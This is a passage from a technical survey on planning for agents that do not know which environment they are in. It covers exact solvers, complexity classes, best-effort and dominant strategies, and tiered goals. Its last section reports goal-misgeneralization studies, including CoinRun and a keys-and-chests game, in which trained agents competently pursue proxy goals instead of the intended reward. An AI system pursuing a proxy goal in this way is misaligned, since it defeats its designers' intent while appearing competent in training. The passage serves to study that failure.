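The extra computation came mainly from the number of environments. In a separate comparison on 3 × 3 grids with one valuable rock, finding a robust policy took 2 times as long as solving all the individual POMDPs with two rocks, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. The robust policy earned almost as much as policies designed for a known environment, and far more than such a policy earns in the worst case when it is designed for the wrong environment.

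In May 2026, Brice and colleagues published a faster exact method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It keeps a separate belief about the state for each environment and deletes an environment when the observations rule it out. For each combination of beliefs that can arise, the method computes what each possible policy would earn in every environment and discards any policy that another matches or beats in all of them. It needs only one number per environment for each policy, whereas the older method's vectors have an entry for every combination of state and environment. This probably explains much of the difference in speed.

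They also prove that with n environments, a mix of at most n deterministic policies is enough. With two environments, we can plot each deterministic policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected rewards in the two. The mixes fill the polygon around these points. A mix with the best guarantee lies on an edge of the polygon, so it needs at most the two policies at the ends of that edge.

The next table compares the two tools on some of their test problems, again with a one-hour limit and times in seconds. Brice and colleagues set the older tool to allow no approximation error, and report that allowing some did not significantly change its running time.

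| Problem | Reachable states | Environments | Steps | Older tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample | 26 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| RockSample | 35 | 2 | 6 | 43 | 19 |
| RockSample | 32 | 2 | 7 | over an hour | 154 |
| RockSample | 574 | 35 | 5 | over an hour | 784 |
| Robot navigation | 48 | 2 | 2 | 304 | 0.02 |
| Robot navigation | 48 | 2 | 6 | over an hour | 914 |
| Friend-or-foe identification | 15 | 3 | 6 | over an hour | 271 |

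The new tool can handle hundreds of states and dozens of environments, but only a few steps, and the longest task it solved had seven. Brice and colleagues suggest approximating an endless task by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps. In Bovy and colleagues' experiments, each reward counted for 5 per cent less than the same reward one step earlier, so the first seven steps carry only about 30 per cent of the total weight. Covering 99 per cent of the weight would take 90 steps, so the exact method cannot yet replace AB-HSVI for tasks of this kind.

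## How much computation the guarantee costs

Some of the programs in the previous section ran out of time on problems with a few dozen states. A better program might be faster, but some of the computation is unavoidable. Complexity theorists study that part by working out how the time or memory an algorithm needs on the hardest problems grows with n, the length of the problem's description.

### Complexity classes

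The results in this section use six classes of problems:

- **P:** an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of n, such as n³, limits the number of steps.
- **NP:** an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- **PSPACE:** an algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time.
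- **EXPTIME:** an algorithm can solve it in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
- **EXPSPACE:** an algorithm can solve it with an exponential amount of memory.
- **2EXPTIME:** an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps.

Each class contains the ones before it. When n is 20, n³ is 8,000 and 2ⁿ is about a million, while 2^(2ⁿ) has more than 300,000 digits.

A problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would give a fast algorithm for the whole class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. Problems complete for EXPTIME, EXPSPACE or 2EXPTIME provably have none. Other problems are undecidable, which means no algorithm solves every case, however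 long it runs.

The table shows how much computation it takes to decide whether a suitable strategy exists, or to approximate the best value. It includes a result from *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (Doyen, 2024) on games where an opponent keeps making moves that the agent can't see.

| Problem | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of deterministic environments, LTL goal | PSPACE-complete | De Giacomo and colleagues |
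| The same, with a compact description | EXPSPACE-complete | De Giacomo and colleagues |
| LTLf synthesis, all inputs visible | 2EXPTIME-complete | Alon and colleagues |
| LTLf synthesis, some inputs hidden | 2EXPTIME-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi |
| Game with hidden moves, sure winning | EXPTIME-complete | Doyen |
| Multiple-environment MDP, probability 1 | PSPACE-complete; in P for a fixed number of environments | Chatterjee and colleagues |
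| Multiple-environment MDP, probability arbitrarily near 1 | PSPACE-complete; in P for a fixed number of environments | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Multiple-environment MDP, approximating the worst-case value | in EXPSPACE; NP-hard for two environments | Bordais and Raskin |
| Multi-environment POMDP, worst-case reward over a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Brice and colleagues |
| POMDP, reaching a target with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
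| POMDP, reaching a target with probability arbitrarily near 1 | undecidable | Chatterjee and colleagues |

The meaning of n varies between rows. For LTLf synthesis, n is the length of a formula, and a short formula can describe an enormous number of situations. For MDPs, n is the size of a description that lists every state and transition. The 2EXPTIME entries therefore mean that the amount of computation is large compared with the length of the formula, not that writing a task as a formula makes it harder.

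In 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues gave an algorithm for approximating worst-case values that needs a doubly exponential amount of memory. Bordais and Raskin reduced this to an exponential amount in February 2026, and to a polynomial amount if probabilities are written in unary, so that 1/1000 takes about a thousand symbols instead of a few digits. The notation matters because a few extra digits can describe two environments that differ very slightly. The number of observations needed to tell such environments apart can grow exponentially with the number of digits, and the algorithm has to track the agent's belief through all of those observations.

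### Where the cost comes from

For a finite list of deterministic environments, the cost comes from running all of them in parallel. The first railway grid has 16 states, because the car can be in eight cells and the train in two. The cave has 12. A list of two such grids and the cave therefore has

16 × 16 × 12 = 3,072 joint states.

The relation ≡ can group three environments in five ways, which raises the number of states to 15,360. The automaton for "visit A and B again and again and never crash" has three states, and the search runs a copy in each environment, so the goal multiplies the total by 27. The counter that checks the environments in turn multiplies it by another three, giving about 1.2 million. The search may reach only a small fraction of these states, but as the number of environments grows, even a small fraction soon becomes too large. Ten environments of 16 states have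 about 10¹² joint states and 115,975 possible groupings, even before counting the goal's states.

But one joint state of these ten environments takes 40 bits to store, plus a few more for the grouping and the goal. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the search can build the graph as it goes. It needs to store only the current state and the accepting state that the loop must return to. The memory therefore stays polynomial, although the time can be exponential.

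A compact description can describe exponentially many environments. Suppose the agent knows how a machine works but not how its 20 switches are set at the start. The description has only 20 variables, but it covers about a million environments, one for each combination of settings. A joint state has to record what has happened in each one, so the memory needed can also grow exponentially.

In a multiple-environment MDP, the cost comes mainly from the sets of environments that may remain possible. With |E| environments there are 2^|E| such sets, and the algorithm for winning with probability 1 may have to solve a problem for each. With |Q| states and |A| actions, Chatterjee and colleagues show that its running time is at most proportional to

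|Q|⁴ · |E| · |A| · 2^|E|.

If the number of environments is fixed, the last factor is a constant and the time is polynomial in the number of states. If it isn't fixed, an algorithm can still save memory. The set of environments the agent considers possible can only shrink, so a run passes through at most |E| different sets. The algorithm can keep one such sequence of sets in memory and recompute the others when it needs them.

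A POMDP doesn't have this structure, because the set of possible states can grow again after it has shrunk. This raises the complexity of reaching a target with probability 1 from PSPACE to EXPTIME. The difference is larger for some other goals. According to *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, the goal of eventually staying in a given area forever is undecidable for POMDPs even with probability 1, but remains in PSPACE when the only thing hidden from the agent is which environment it is in.

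### Why no encoding removes the cost

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* sketches a proof that winning with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard. The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, whose truth is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, into lists of environments. Its example is

∀x ∃y [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)].

This means that for each value of x, some value of y makes both clauses true. The first clause requires x or y to be true, and the second requires x or y to be false. The formula is true because y can always take the opposite value to x.

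The translation creates one environment for each clause. In both environments, a coin flip sets x, and the agent sees the result before setting y. The run reaches the target if x and y make that environment's clause true, and fails otherwise. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and must win with probability 1, so it has to make both clauses true for either result of the coin flip. It can do this by setting y to the opposite of x.

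If the formula began with ∃y ∀x instead, the agent would have to set y before the coin flip. It would have no winning strategy, because one result of the flip would make a clause false. The formula is also false with the quantifiers in this order.

The translation works for any number of variables and clauses. Coin flips set the variables that follow ∀, and the agent sets those that follow ∃. The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. A computer can translate a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses almost instantly, producing 300 environments with about 300 states each.

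Suppose a computer could quickly encode any list of environments in a way that always made the search fast. Anyone could then quickly learn whether a formula was true by translating it into environments, applying the encoding and running the search. This would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. So unless P equals PSPACE, no such encoding can work for every list, though one may work very well for the lists that a particular designer cares about.

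The environments in this proof have no loops, and each is easy on its own, because an agent that knew its clause would only have to make that one clause true. The problem is hard because the same choices have to satisfy all the clauses.

The proof uses more environments as the formula gets longer, so it doesn't conflict with the polynomial-time result for a fixed number of environments. But that result covers only probabilities of 1 or arbitrarily near 1. For lower values, Raskin and Sankur proved that approximation is NP-hard even for two environments without loops. Finding a strategy that guarantees an 80 per cent chance of success may therefore take more computation than finding one that guarantees certainty.

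### Why hidden inputs don't raise the class

In LTLf synthesis, the automaton for the formula usually takes the most computation. After each step, the remaining goal is a logical combination of parts of the original formula. If there are n parts, they can be true or false in 2ⁿ ways. Each combination is either true or false for each of those ways, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different combinations: 16 for two parts, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

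De Giacomo and Vardi found that the usual belief-state method for handling hidden inputs adds another exponential, raising the running time to triply exponential (3EXPTIME). The method tracks sets of automaton states, and an automaton with 2^(2ⁿ) states has 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) such sets.

Their projection method avoids this increase. Its nondeterministic automaton needs only about 2ⁿ states, and erasing the hidden variables adds none. Making the automaton deterministic then increases the number of states exponentially, so the total is again about 2^(2ⁿ).

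Alon and colleagues reach the same bound with belief states, which they write as conjunctions. Joining combinations of the n parts with "and" gives another combination of the same parts, so the total of 2^(2ⁿ) already includes it. Many different sets of automaton states have the same conjunction, so the algorithm can treat those sets as one.

Hidden inputs can't lower the class either, because a problem in which the agent sees everything is a special case with no hidden inputs.

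### How much memory a strategy may need

Chatterjee and colleagues show that |Q| · |E| · 2^|E| memory states are always enough for winning with probability 1 in a multiple-environment MDP, where |Q| is the number of states and |E| is the number of environments. With 16 states and ten environments, the bound is 163,840 memory states.

Some tasks need exponentially many. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* gives an example, restated here with junctions, that has 2n environments. The agent first passes n junctions, where the environment sends it left or right. Each junction has two environments of its own, one that always sends the agent left there and one that always sends it right, while all the others choose at random. If the agent goes right, it can rule out the environment that always sends it left at that junction.

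After n junctions, the agent has ruled out n environments and n remain. It then gets n guesses and wins if one of them is the actual environment. To be sure of winning, it must guess exactly the n that remain, so it has to remember which way it went at every junction. With n = 20, the task has 40 environments and 80 states, but every winning strategy needs at least 2²⁰ memory states, or about a million.

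The agent can store these turns in 20 bits, but 20 bits can take about a million different states. This is a problem for a designer who wants to write the strategy as a table with an entry for each memory state. It is also why an algorithm can use little memory to decide that a winning strategy exists and still be unable to write one out in the same amount of memory.

If the designer allows only memoryless strategies, the problem becomes NP-complete. Such a strategy is a table with one action for each state, which is small enough to guess and then check in each environment. This restriction reduces the computation but can miss a solution, as in the junction task, which has no winning memoryless strategy.

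Bovy and colleagues studied a similar restriction in October 2026, for agents that maximize reward over a fixed number of steps using only the time and their latest observation. The problem is NP-complete for one POMDP, but for several it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The difficulty of that problem lies between NP and PSPACE. Polynomials appear because the agent may need to randomize at several steps, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities at each step.

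### What lowers the cost

A designer can sometimes shorten the list of environments without weakening the guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if two environments allow the same transitions, a finite-memory strategy that wins with probability 1 in one also does so in the other. For example, a thousand environments that differ only in how likely a robot's gripper is to slip count as one, as long as each probability is strictly between 0 and 1. This works only for guarantees of winning with probability 1, because lower chances of winning depend on the exact transition probabilities.

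An algorithm also needs less computation if the agent can tell environments apart early. Suppose the first observation splits ten deterministic environments of 16 states into five pairs. The agent's choices in one pair then don't restrict its choices in another, so the algorithm can solve the pairs separately, with five searches over 256 joint states each instead of one search over about 10¹².

The guarantee requires almost no extra computation if any positive probability of success is enough. An algorithm only has to solve each environment separately, because the agent can then pick one of the resulting strategies at random and have some chance of picking the right one. In the two-door problem, this random choice is the coin flip.

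Restricting the goal can avoid the doubly exponential automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues mention one such restriction, a fragment of LTL called GR(1). Its goals have the form "if the environment does these things again and again, the agent does those things again and again", plus rules that every step must obey. "Visit A and B again and again and never crash" fits this form. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that when the agent sees everything, an algorithm can solve such problems in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. But the number of states may be exponential in the number of variables, and with hidden inputs, the algorithm would again have to track sets of possible situations.

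Restricting what the agent observes has less predictable effects. For total reward over a fixed number of steps, Bovy and colleagues compare the problem's computational complexity with one environment and with several. If the agent sees the state, the problem is in P for one environment and PSPACE-complete for several. It is NP-complete in both cases if the agent sees nothing, or if it sees part of the state and neither the transitions nor the observations involve chance.

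If the environment is drawn at random, it becomes one more hidden fact. An agent that sees nothing still has a single problem of the same kind, but an agent that normally sees the whole state now faces something hidden, so its problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. Bovy and colleagues also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if the environments differ only in which sensor reading belongs to which state.

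Some POMDPs avoid undecidability because they resemble multiple-environment MDPs. When the only hidden fact is which fixed environment the agent is in, new observations never increase the agent's uncertainty on average. Bordais and Raskin prove that one can convert any POMDP with this property into a multiple-environment MDP with a known distribution over the environments. The converted model may be exponentially larger, but an algorithm can approximate its value.

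### Worst-case bounds and running times

A worst-case bound can be far above what a particular problem needs. The formula Ψ, used earlier for the controller with one hidden input, has 15 parts if we count every subformula, so the bound on the number of belief states is 2^(2¹⁵), which has 9,865 digits. The construction produces four belief states: Ψ, ψ₁, ψ₂ and "nothing left to do".

An algorithm with a higher worst-case bound can also perform better in practice. In tests by Tabajara and Vardi, the belief-state method often outperformed projection even though its worst-case bound is exponentially higher, partly because its automata had a more compact symbolic representation. ltlfsynt-po uses decision diagrams to keep its representation compact too, but its worst case is still doubly exponential.

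*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* describes a prototype called PAGE that gives up the guarantee of polynomial memory to run faster. It explores only some combinations of a state and a set of possible environments, and stops once it can decide whether the agent can win from the starting state. It also reuses its results. If the agent can win from a state when any of five environments is possible, it can also win from there when only three of those five are, so PAGE stores only the largest winning sets. In tests with limits of 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes, PAGE was faster than a general POMDP method on almost all the problems.

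## What to do when no single strategy works

An algorithm that finds no winning strategy usually reports only that none exists. The designer then has to find out which environments conflict before she can decide what to change. If she can't change anything, she can still ask for a strategy with a weaker guarantee.

### Finding the conflict

Sometimes no single strategy works because the agent couldn't succeed in one of the environments even if it knew it was there. The designer can find such environments by solving each one separately. If each has its own winning strategy, the problem is that some environments require different actions after the same observation history, as L and R do at the two doors.

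Even if every pair of environments has a common winning strategy, there may be no strategy that wins in all of them. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors that look alike, and the agent may open two of them. In environment 1 the prize is behind door 1, and likewise for environments 2 and 3. The strategy "open door 1, then door 2 if the room is empty" wins in environments 1 and 2, and similar strategies work for the other two pairs. But no strategy wins in all three, because the agent sees the same empty room whichever of the other two doors hides the prize, and it can open only one of them. With n doors and n − 1 attempts, any n − 1 of the environments have a common winning strategy but all n together don't, so a conflict can involve any number of environments.

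The designer can isolate a conflict without trying every combination. She takes one environment off the list and runs the algorithm on the rest. If there is still no winning strategy, she leaves that environment out for good. Otherwise, she puts it back. Once she has done this for each environment, the remaining list has no winning strategy, but it would have one if she removed any one environment. Suppose the original list also contained an environment 4, in which the prize is behind door 1 and a lamp above that door is lit. The agent sees the lamp at once, so environment 4 doesn't restrict its choices in the other three. The procedure drops environment 4 and keeps 1, 2 and 3. A long list may contain several conflicts, so she may have to repeat the procedure after resolving one.

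Goals can conflict in the same way. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) defines a "realisable core" as a set of goals that one strategy can guarantee together, but that no strategy can guarantee along with any of the remaining goals. A designer can use a core to see which goals she can keep, and a minimal conflict to find where something has to change.

### Changing the agent or the task

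A new sensor can resolve a conflict without identifying the environment. If a light shows whether the prize is behind door 1, the agent opens door 1 when the light is on and doors 2 and 3 when it is off. One yes-or-no reading can also be enough for four doors if it divides them into two pairs, but not for five, because one of the readings would leave at least three doors, more than the agent can open. The designer has to pay for the sensor and accept a narrower guarantee, which covers only environments where the sensor is right.

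An action that gathers information, such as knocking on a door and listening, can do the same job. It takes time, and it must be harmless in every environment still possible. Opening a door also gives the agent information, but it uses up an attempt. If the agent could close the door on an empty room and get its attempt back, it would win in all three environments. Making early actions reversible therefore lets the agent learn by trying, though it may have to work more slowly or keep resources in reserve.

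Removing environment 3 from the set also makes the problem solvable, without extra equipment or a loss of speed. But the designer gives up the guarantee for environment 3, where the agent will open two empty rooms. Removing any one of the three environments would resolve the conflict, so she has to judge which is least likely or where failure would do the least harm.

The agent can also ask for help. In the model, asking is another action that gathers information, and the answer is an observation. At the three doors, the agent only needs to ask "Is it behind door 1?" For this to work, the person must answer correctly in every environment in the set, and the agent must ask before it does anything it can't undo. If nobody answers in some environments, the original conflict remains among them. The designer can let the agent stop safely when it gets no reply, but that lowers the goal.

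### Asking for less when conditions are worse

Lowering the goal everywhere would waste good conditions. Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, therefore pair each level of assumptions with its own goal. Their example is a robot in a corridor that can walk or run:

- If every movement succeeds without damage, the robot must reach its destination undamaged.
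- If movement may scratch it, the robot must still reach its destination.
- If walking may fail and running may break it, the robot must return to base for servicing.

The robot starts with the most favourable model and moves to a weaker one only when it observes something the current model rules out. It has to walk from the start, although running would be faster, because running might break it and a broken robot can't meet even the lowest goal. The fallback goals therefore restrict what the robot does even while everything goes well.

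An agent can also have a series of increasingly demanding goals within one environment. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must clean an office and should preferably clean a laboratory too. A building manager may close the gates to the laboratory while the robot is inside. The robot can guarantee that the office gets cleaned by starting there, and can then clean the laboratory if the gates are still open. At every moment, the method guarantees as many of the goals as it can and keeps open the chance of achieving more. The extra computation grows only with the square of the number of goals.

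If no goal has priority over the others, the designer must decide what "as many as possible" means. Cao and colleagues describe a robot that should visit five rooms. One path always leads to room 1. On another, the environment decides whether the robot can visit rooms 2 and 3 or rooms 4 and 5. A designer who needs to name the achieved goals in advance should choose the path to room 1. If only the number of rooms matters, the other path is better, because the robot can always visit two. Both versions of the problem are 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis.

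### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

A designer who has to keep the original goal and environments can still rule out strategies that fail needlessly. Let W(σ) be the set of environments in which strategy σ reaches the goal. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2023), in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, compare three guarantees:

- **Winning:** W(σ) contains every environment in the set.
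- **Dominant:** W(σ) contains W(τ) for every strategy τ. In other words, σ does at least as well as every other strategy in every environment.
- **Best-effort:** no strategy τ wins everywhere that σ wins and also somewhere else.

The table applies these definitions to the three doors, with an additional environment that has no prize.

| Doors the agent opens | Prize behind 1 | Prize behind 2 | Prize behind 3 | No prize |
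|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | wins | wins | fails | fails |
| 1, then 3 | wins | fails | wins | fails |
| 2, then 3 | fails | wins | wins | fails |
| 1 only | wins | fails | fails | fails |

If the set contains only environments 1 and 2, "1, then 2" is a winning strategy. If we add the environment without a prize, it is no longer winning but is still dominant, because no strategy can win in that environment. If the set contains environments 1, 2 and 3, no strategy is dominant. The three strategies that open two doors are all best-effort, since each wins in an environment where another fails. "1 only" isn't best-effort in any of these sets, because "1, then 2" wins in environment 2 as well as environment 1.

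A vacuum robot provides a less artificial example of a dominant strategy. The robot can clean one of two rooms at each step, and it must clean a room in the same step that dirt appears there. It can't guarantee this, because both rooms may get dirty at once. But the rule "clean room A if it has dirt, otherwise clean room B" succeeds whenever success is possible.

A strategy is dominant exactly when it wins in every environment where some strategy could win. If the list of environments is finite, a designer can therefore check whether a dominant strategy exists by removing the environments where no strategy can win and looking for one strategy that wins in all the rest.

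Any two dominant strategies win in exactly the same environments, so the designer can pick either. Choosing between two best-effort strategies is a gamble if neither is dominant. A dominant strategy stays dominant when the designer rules out environments, but new information can change which strategies are best-effort. For example, if she learns that the prize is never behind door 3, "1, then 3" stops being best-effort, because "1, then 2" now does strictly better.

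### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

For a finite set of environments, a strategy that wins in as many as possible must be best-effort, because any strategy that beat it would win in more. The designer can also get a best-effort strategy without finding that maximum. She can start with an empty list and add environments one at a time, keeping each only if one strategy can still win in every environment on the list. A strategy that wins in every environment on the final list is best-effort for the whole set. She should try the most important environments first, since keeping one may force her to reject another later.

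The counting argument doesn't work for infinite sets of environments, such as all those that guarantee a temporal-logic assumption, because there could be an endless series of strategies, each better than the last, with no best one. If the agent observes all of the environment's moves, we can instead prove that a best-effort strategy exists by considering each history separately. A history is winning if the agent can guarantee the goal from there, losing if the agent can't reach the goal no matter what the environment does, and pending otherwise. Because there are only three values, one is always the best available. A strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the best available value at every history it can reach.

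To see why, suppose a rival strategy chooses a different action after some history. If the history is winning, the best-effort strategy succeeds, and if it is losing, neither strategy can succeed. If it is pending, the best-effort strategy's action succeeds against some environment, and the rival's action can't guarantee success. An environment may respond differently to the two actions, so in some environment the best-effort strategy wins and the rival fails. The rival therefore can't win everywhere the best-effort strategy does.

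Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, turn this into an algorithm. For finite runs without an assumption about the environment, it solves two games on the same graph:

1. In the game against a hostile environment, it finds the states from which the agent can guarantee the goal, and a strategy for doing so.
2. In the other game, it lets the agent choose the environment's moves too, which reduces the problem to finding a path to the goal.
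3. It combines the results. The agent follows the guaranteed strategy where there is one and otherwise follows the path, as long as there is a path.

Each game takes time proportional to the size of the graph. An ordinary search for a winning strategy needs such a graph anyway, so best-effort synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete. If a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is winning, so the designer loses nothing by asking for a best-effort strategy from the start.

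The designer has to treat an assumption as a set of environments, because using the implication "if the assumption holds, then the goal is met" can make a useless strategy count as best-effort. In an example from *Best-Effort Synthesis*, the droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship, and its captors will dismantle it if it stops while boxes are waiting. With the implication as its goal, loading nothing counts as best-effort, because an environment that breaks the captors' rules might dismantle the droid only if it works. Treating the assumption as a set of environments excludes that environment, so the droid keeps loading.

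### Expected and exceptional environments

A designer may be able to guarantee the goal under normal conditions but not when equipment fails. She can then keep the goal and ask for a strategy that wins in the expected environments and is best-effort in a larger set that includes the exceptional ones. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must take a lift to the roof (*Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors*, 2020).

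The robot starts at the main lift with enough battery for 20 steps, and the service lift is 11 steps away. Normally the main lift arrives within five steps, while the service lift may arrive at any time. In the exceptional environments, one of the lifts may be broken. Waiting at the main lift forever guarantees success under normal conditions but cannot succeed if that lift is broken. Going straight to the service lift is best-effort for the larger set of environments but doesn't guarantee success under normal conditions. Waiting between five and eight steps and then going to the service lift meets both requirements.

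Leaving after exactly five steps isn't necessarily best, because the designer hasn't stated that the service lift's timing is independent of what the robot does. The set therefore includes environments where the robot misses the lift if it waits five steps but catches it if it waits eight.

The 2020 paper proves that these requirements never conflict. If the agent can win in the expected environments, some strategy wins there and is also best-effort for the larger set. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any number of nested sets, each containing the one before. One of its examples is a driver partway up a snowy road who has left her snow tyres at home. Driving on until she slips, then going back for the tyres, wins if the road is clear. It is also best-effort if a second slip in a row would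 leave her stuck. The result doesn't hold for sets that aren't nested. At the two doors, no strategy is best-effort for both the set containing only L and the set containing only R.

### What a worst-case choice can cost

When success is a matter of degree, a strategy with the best worst case may do poorly in ordinary environments. Suppose a designer must choose between a cautious policy that earns 0.5 in each of ten environments and a bold one that earns 1 in nine of them and 0.4 in the other. A designer who wants the best worst case chooses the cautious policy, giving up 0.5 in nine environments to gain 0.1 in one. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best available result in each environment, would favour the bold policy.

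Some of the loss is avoidable, because several policies may have the same worst case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies this for robust MDPs, which specify a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact values. Its example is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind isn't adversarial, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious.

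In a smaller example, an agent starts in a state with no reward, and its goal is to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. Action a₁ takes it there with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ = 0, neither action ever works, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. But a₂ is better for every other value of ξ. If rewards are discounted by 10 per cent per step, always choosing a₂ has a value of about 2.5 when ξ = 0.1 and 6.2 when ξ = 0.5, compared with 1.4 and 4.5 for a₁.

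Abate and colleagues look for a policy that has the best possible worst case and that no other policy strictly dominates. They prove that such a policy exists if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Their algorithm first finds all policies with the best worst case. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest best case. If a tie remains, it compares how quickly each policy's value rises as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and then how slowly it falls as they move away from the best case.

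The researchers tested the method on grids where a robot may slip. For each direction, the robot has one action with a fixed chance of slipping and another whose chance is never higher. Both have the same worst case, so PRISM, a standard tool for analysing MDPs, could choose either. It chose the better action in between 21 and 90 per cent of states, depending largely on which action the researchers had listed first. Adding the best-case comparison raised this to 100 per cent. The running time rose from about 2 seconds to about 4 with 100 states, and from 49 to 54 seconds in one test with 10,000.

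This refinement can't help the designer with the cautious and bold policies, because only the cautious policy has the best worst case. Abate and colleagues propose that future research also consider policies whose worst case is almost as good as the best. A tolerance of 0.1 would let the designer choose the bold policy.

### Is best effort enough for safety?

Being best-effort only means that no other strategy is strictly better, which can be a very weak guarantee. In the two-door example, opening either door is best-effort. The definition also doesn't account for probability, so a strategy that succeeds in one strange environment and fails in every ordinary one may qualify. Once the goal is out of reach, a best-effort strategy may do anything, so a robot whose goal is "never damage anything" would have no reason to be careful after it first scratches something.

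The problem is worse when actions use up a resource such as energy. Suppose a robot can take a road that uses 10 units of energy and always leads to its destination, or a shortcut that uses 2 units if someone opens a gate and traps the robot otherwise. No strategy strictly dominates the shortcut, because the shortcut uses less energy when the gate opens. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) calls such behaviour "overly optimistic" and proposes "admissible winning" strategies, which no other strategy strictly dominates and which also guarantee reaching the goal from every point where a guarantee is possible. The second condition rules out the shortcut, because the robot could have guaranteed its arrival by taking the road.

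The cleaning robot needs a similar restriction. A best-effort strategy for cleaning both the office and the laboratory may start with the laboratory, where the manager can lock the robot in. The office then stays dirty. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this by guaranteeing the office first and making a best effort only for the rest. A designer can also put safety on the lowest rung of the ladder, so that the agent must guarantee it before pursuing other goals. She can add further rungs for limiting damage, so that the robot with the scratch still has a reason to prevent more.

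This answers the objection only if the agent can guarantee the safety goal. If it can't, a best-effort strategy still exists, and a tool that returns it without a warning may give the designer false confidence. The algorithm in *Best-Effort Synthesis* already computes the states from which the agent can guarantee the goal, so the tool can check whether the starting state is among them and warn her if it isn't.

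## Why a policy that did well in training can pursue the wrong goal elsewhere

When a set of environments is too large for exact computation, a designer can train a policy instead. Training raises the policy's average reward across the sampled environments, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well in others. A policy that did well in training can fail in use for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

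The two doors can illustrate all three. Suppose a designer trains an agent only in environment L, where the prize is behind the left door, and then uses it in R, where the prize is behind the right door.

- **Indistinguishable environments:** the doors look the same in L and R, so no policy serves both, and more training in L cannot help.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** an arrow points to the prize, so the agent sees "arrow left" in training and "arrow right" in use. Following the arrow would succeed in both. But always opening the left door earned just as much in training, and the agent may have learned to do that.
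- **A wrong goal:** the designer rewarded the agent for opening the left door, as a stand-in for finding the prize. The agent opens the left door in R and would still earn the full reward.

To find out which failure has occurred, the designer can first score the agent's behaviour in use with the training reward. A high score means the stated goal was wrong. If the score is low, she can check whether any policy could have done well in both training and use, given what the agent observes. If one could, and the agent is competently pursuing something else, its goal has misgeneralized. In that case the agent could tell the environments apart, but the two goals earned the same reward in training.

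### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether trained agents can handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game CoinRun in the first experiments to demonstrate this kind of failure. They trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places the agents could reach, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

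An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. The agent kept moving to the right, past the coin, instead of seeking it out.

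"Go right" simplifies what the agents in the original experiments learned. They were trained using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and that the coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through the wall in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value reaching the wall, although both had trained on a reward for the coin.

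An agent can learn a proxy goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the intended goal in training. In another of the researchers' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

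### Correct feedback and a wrong goal

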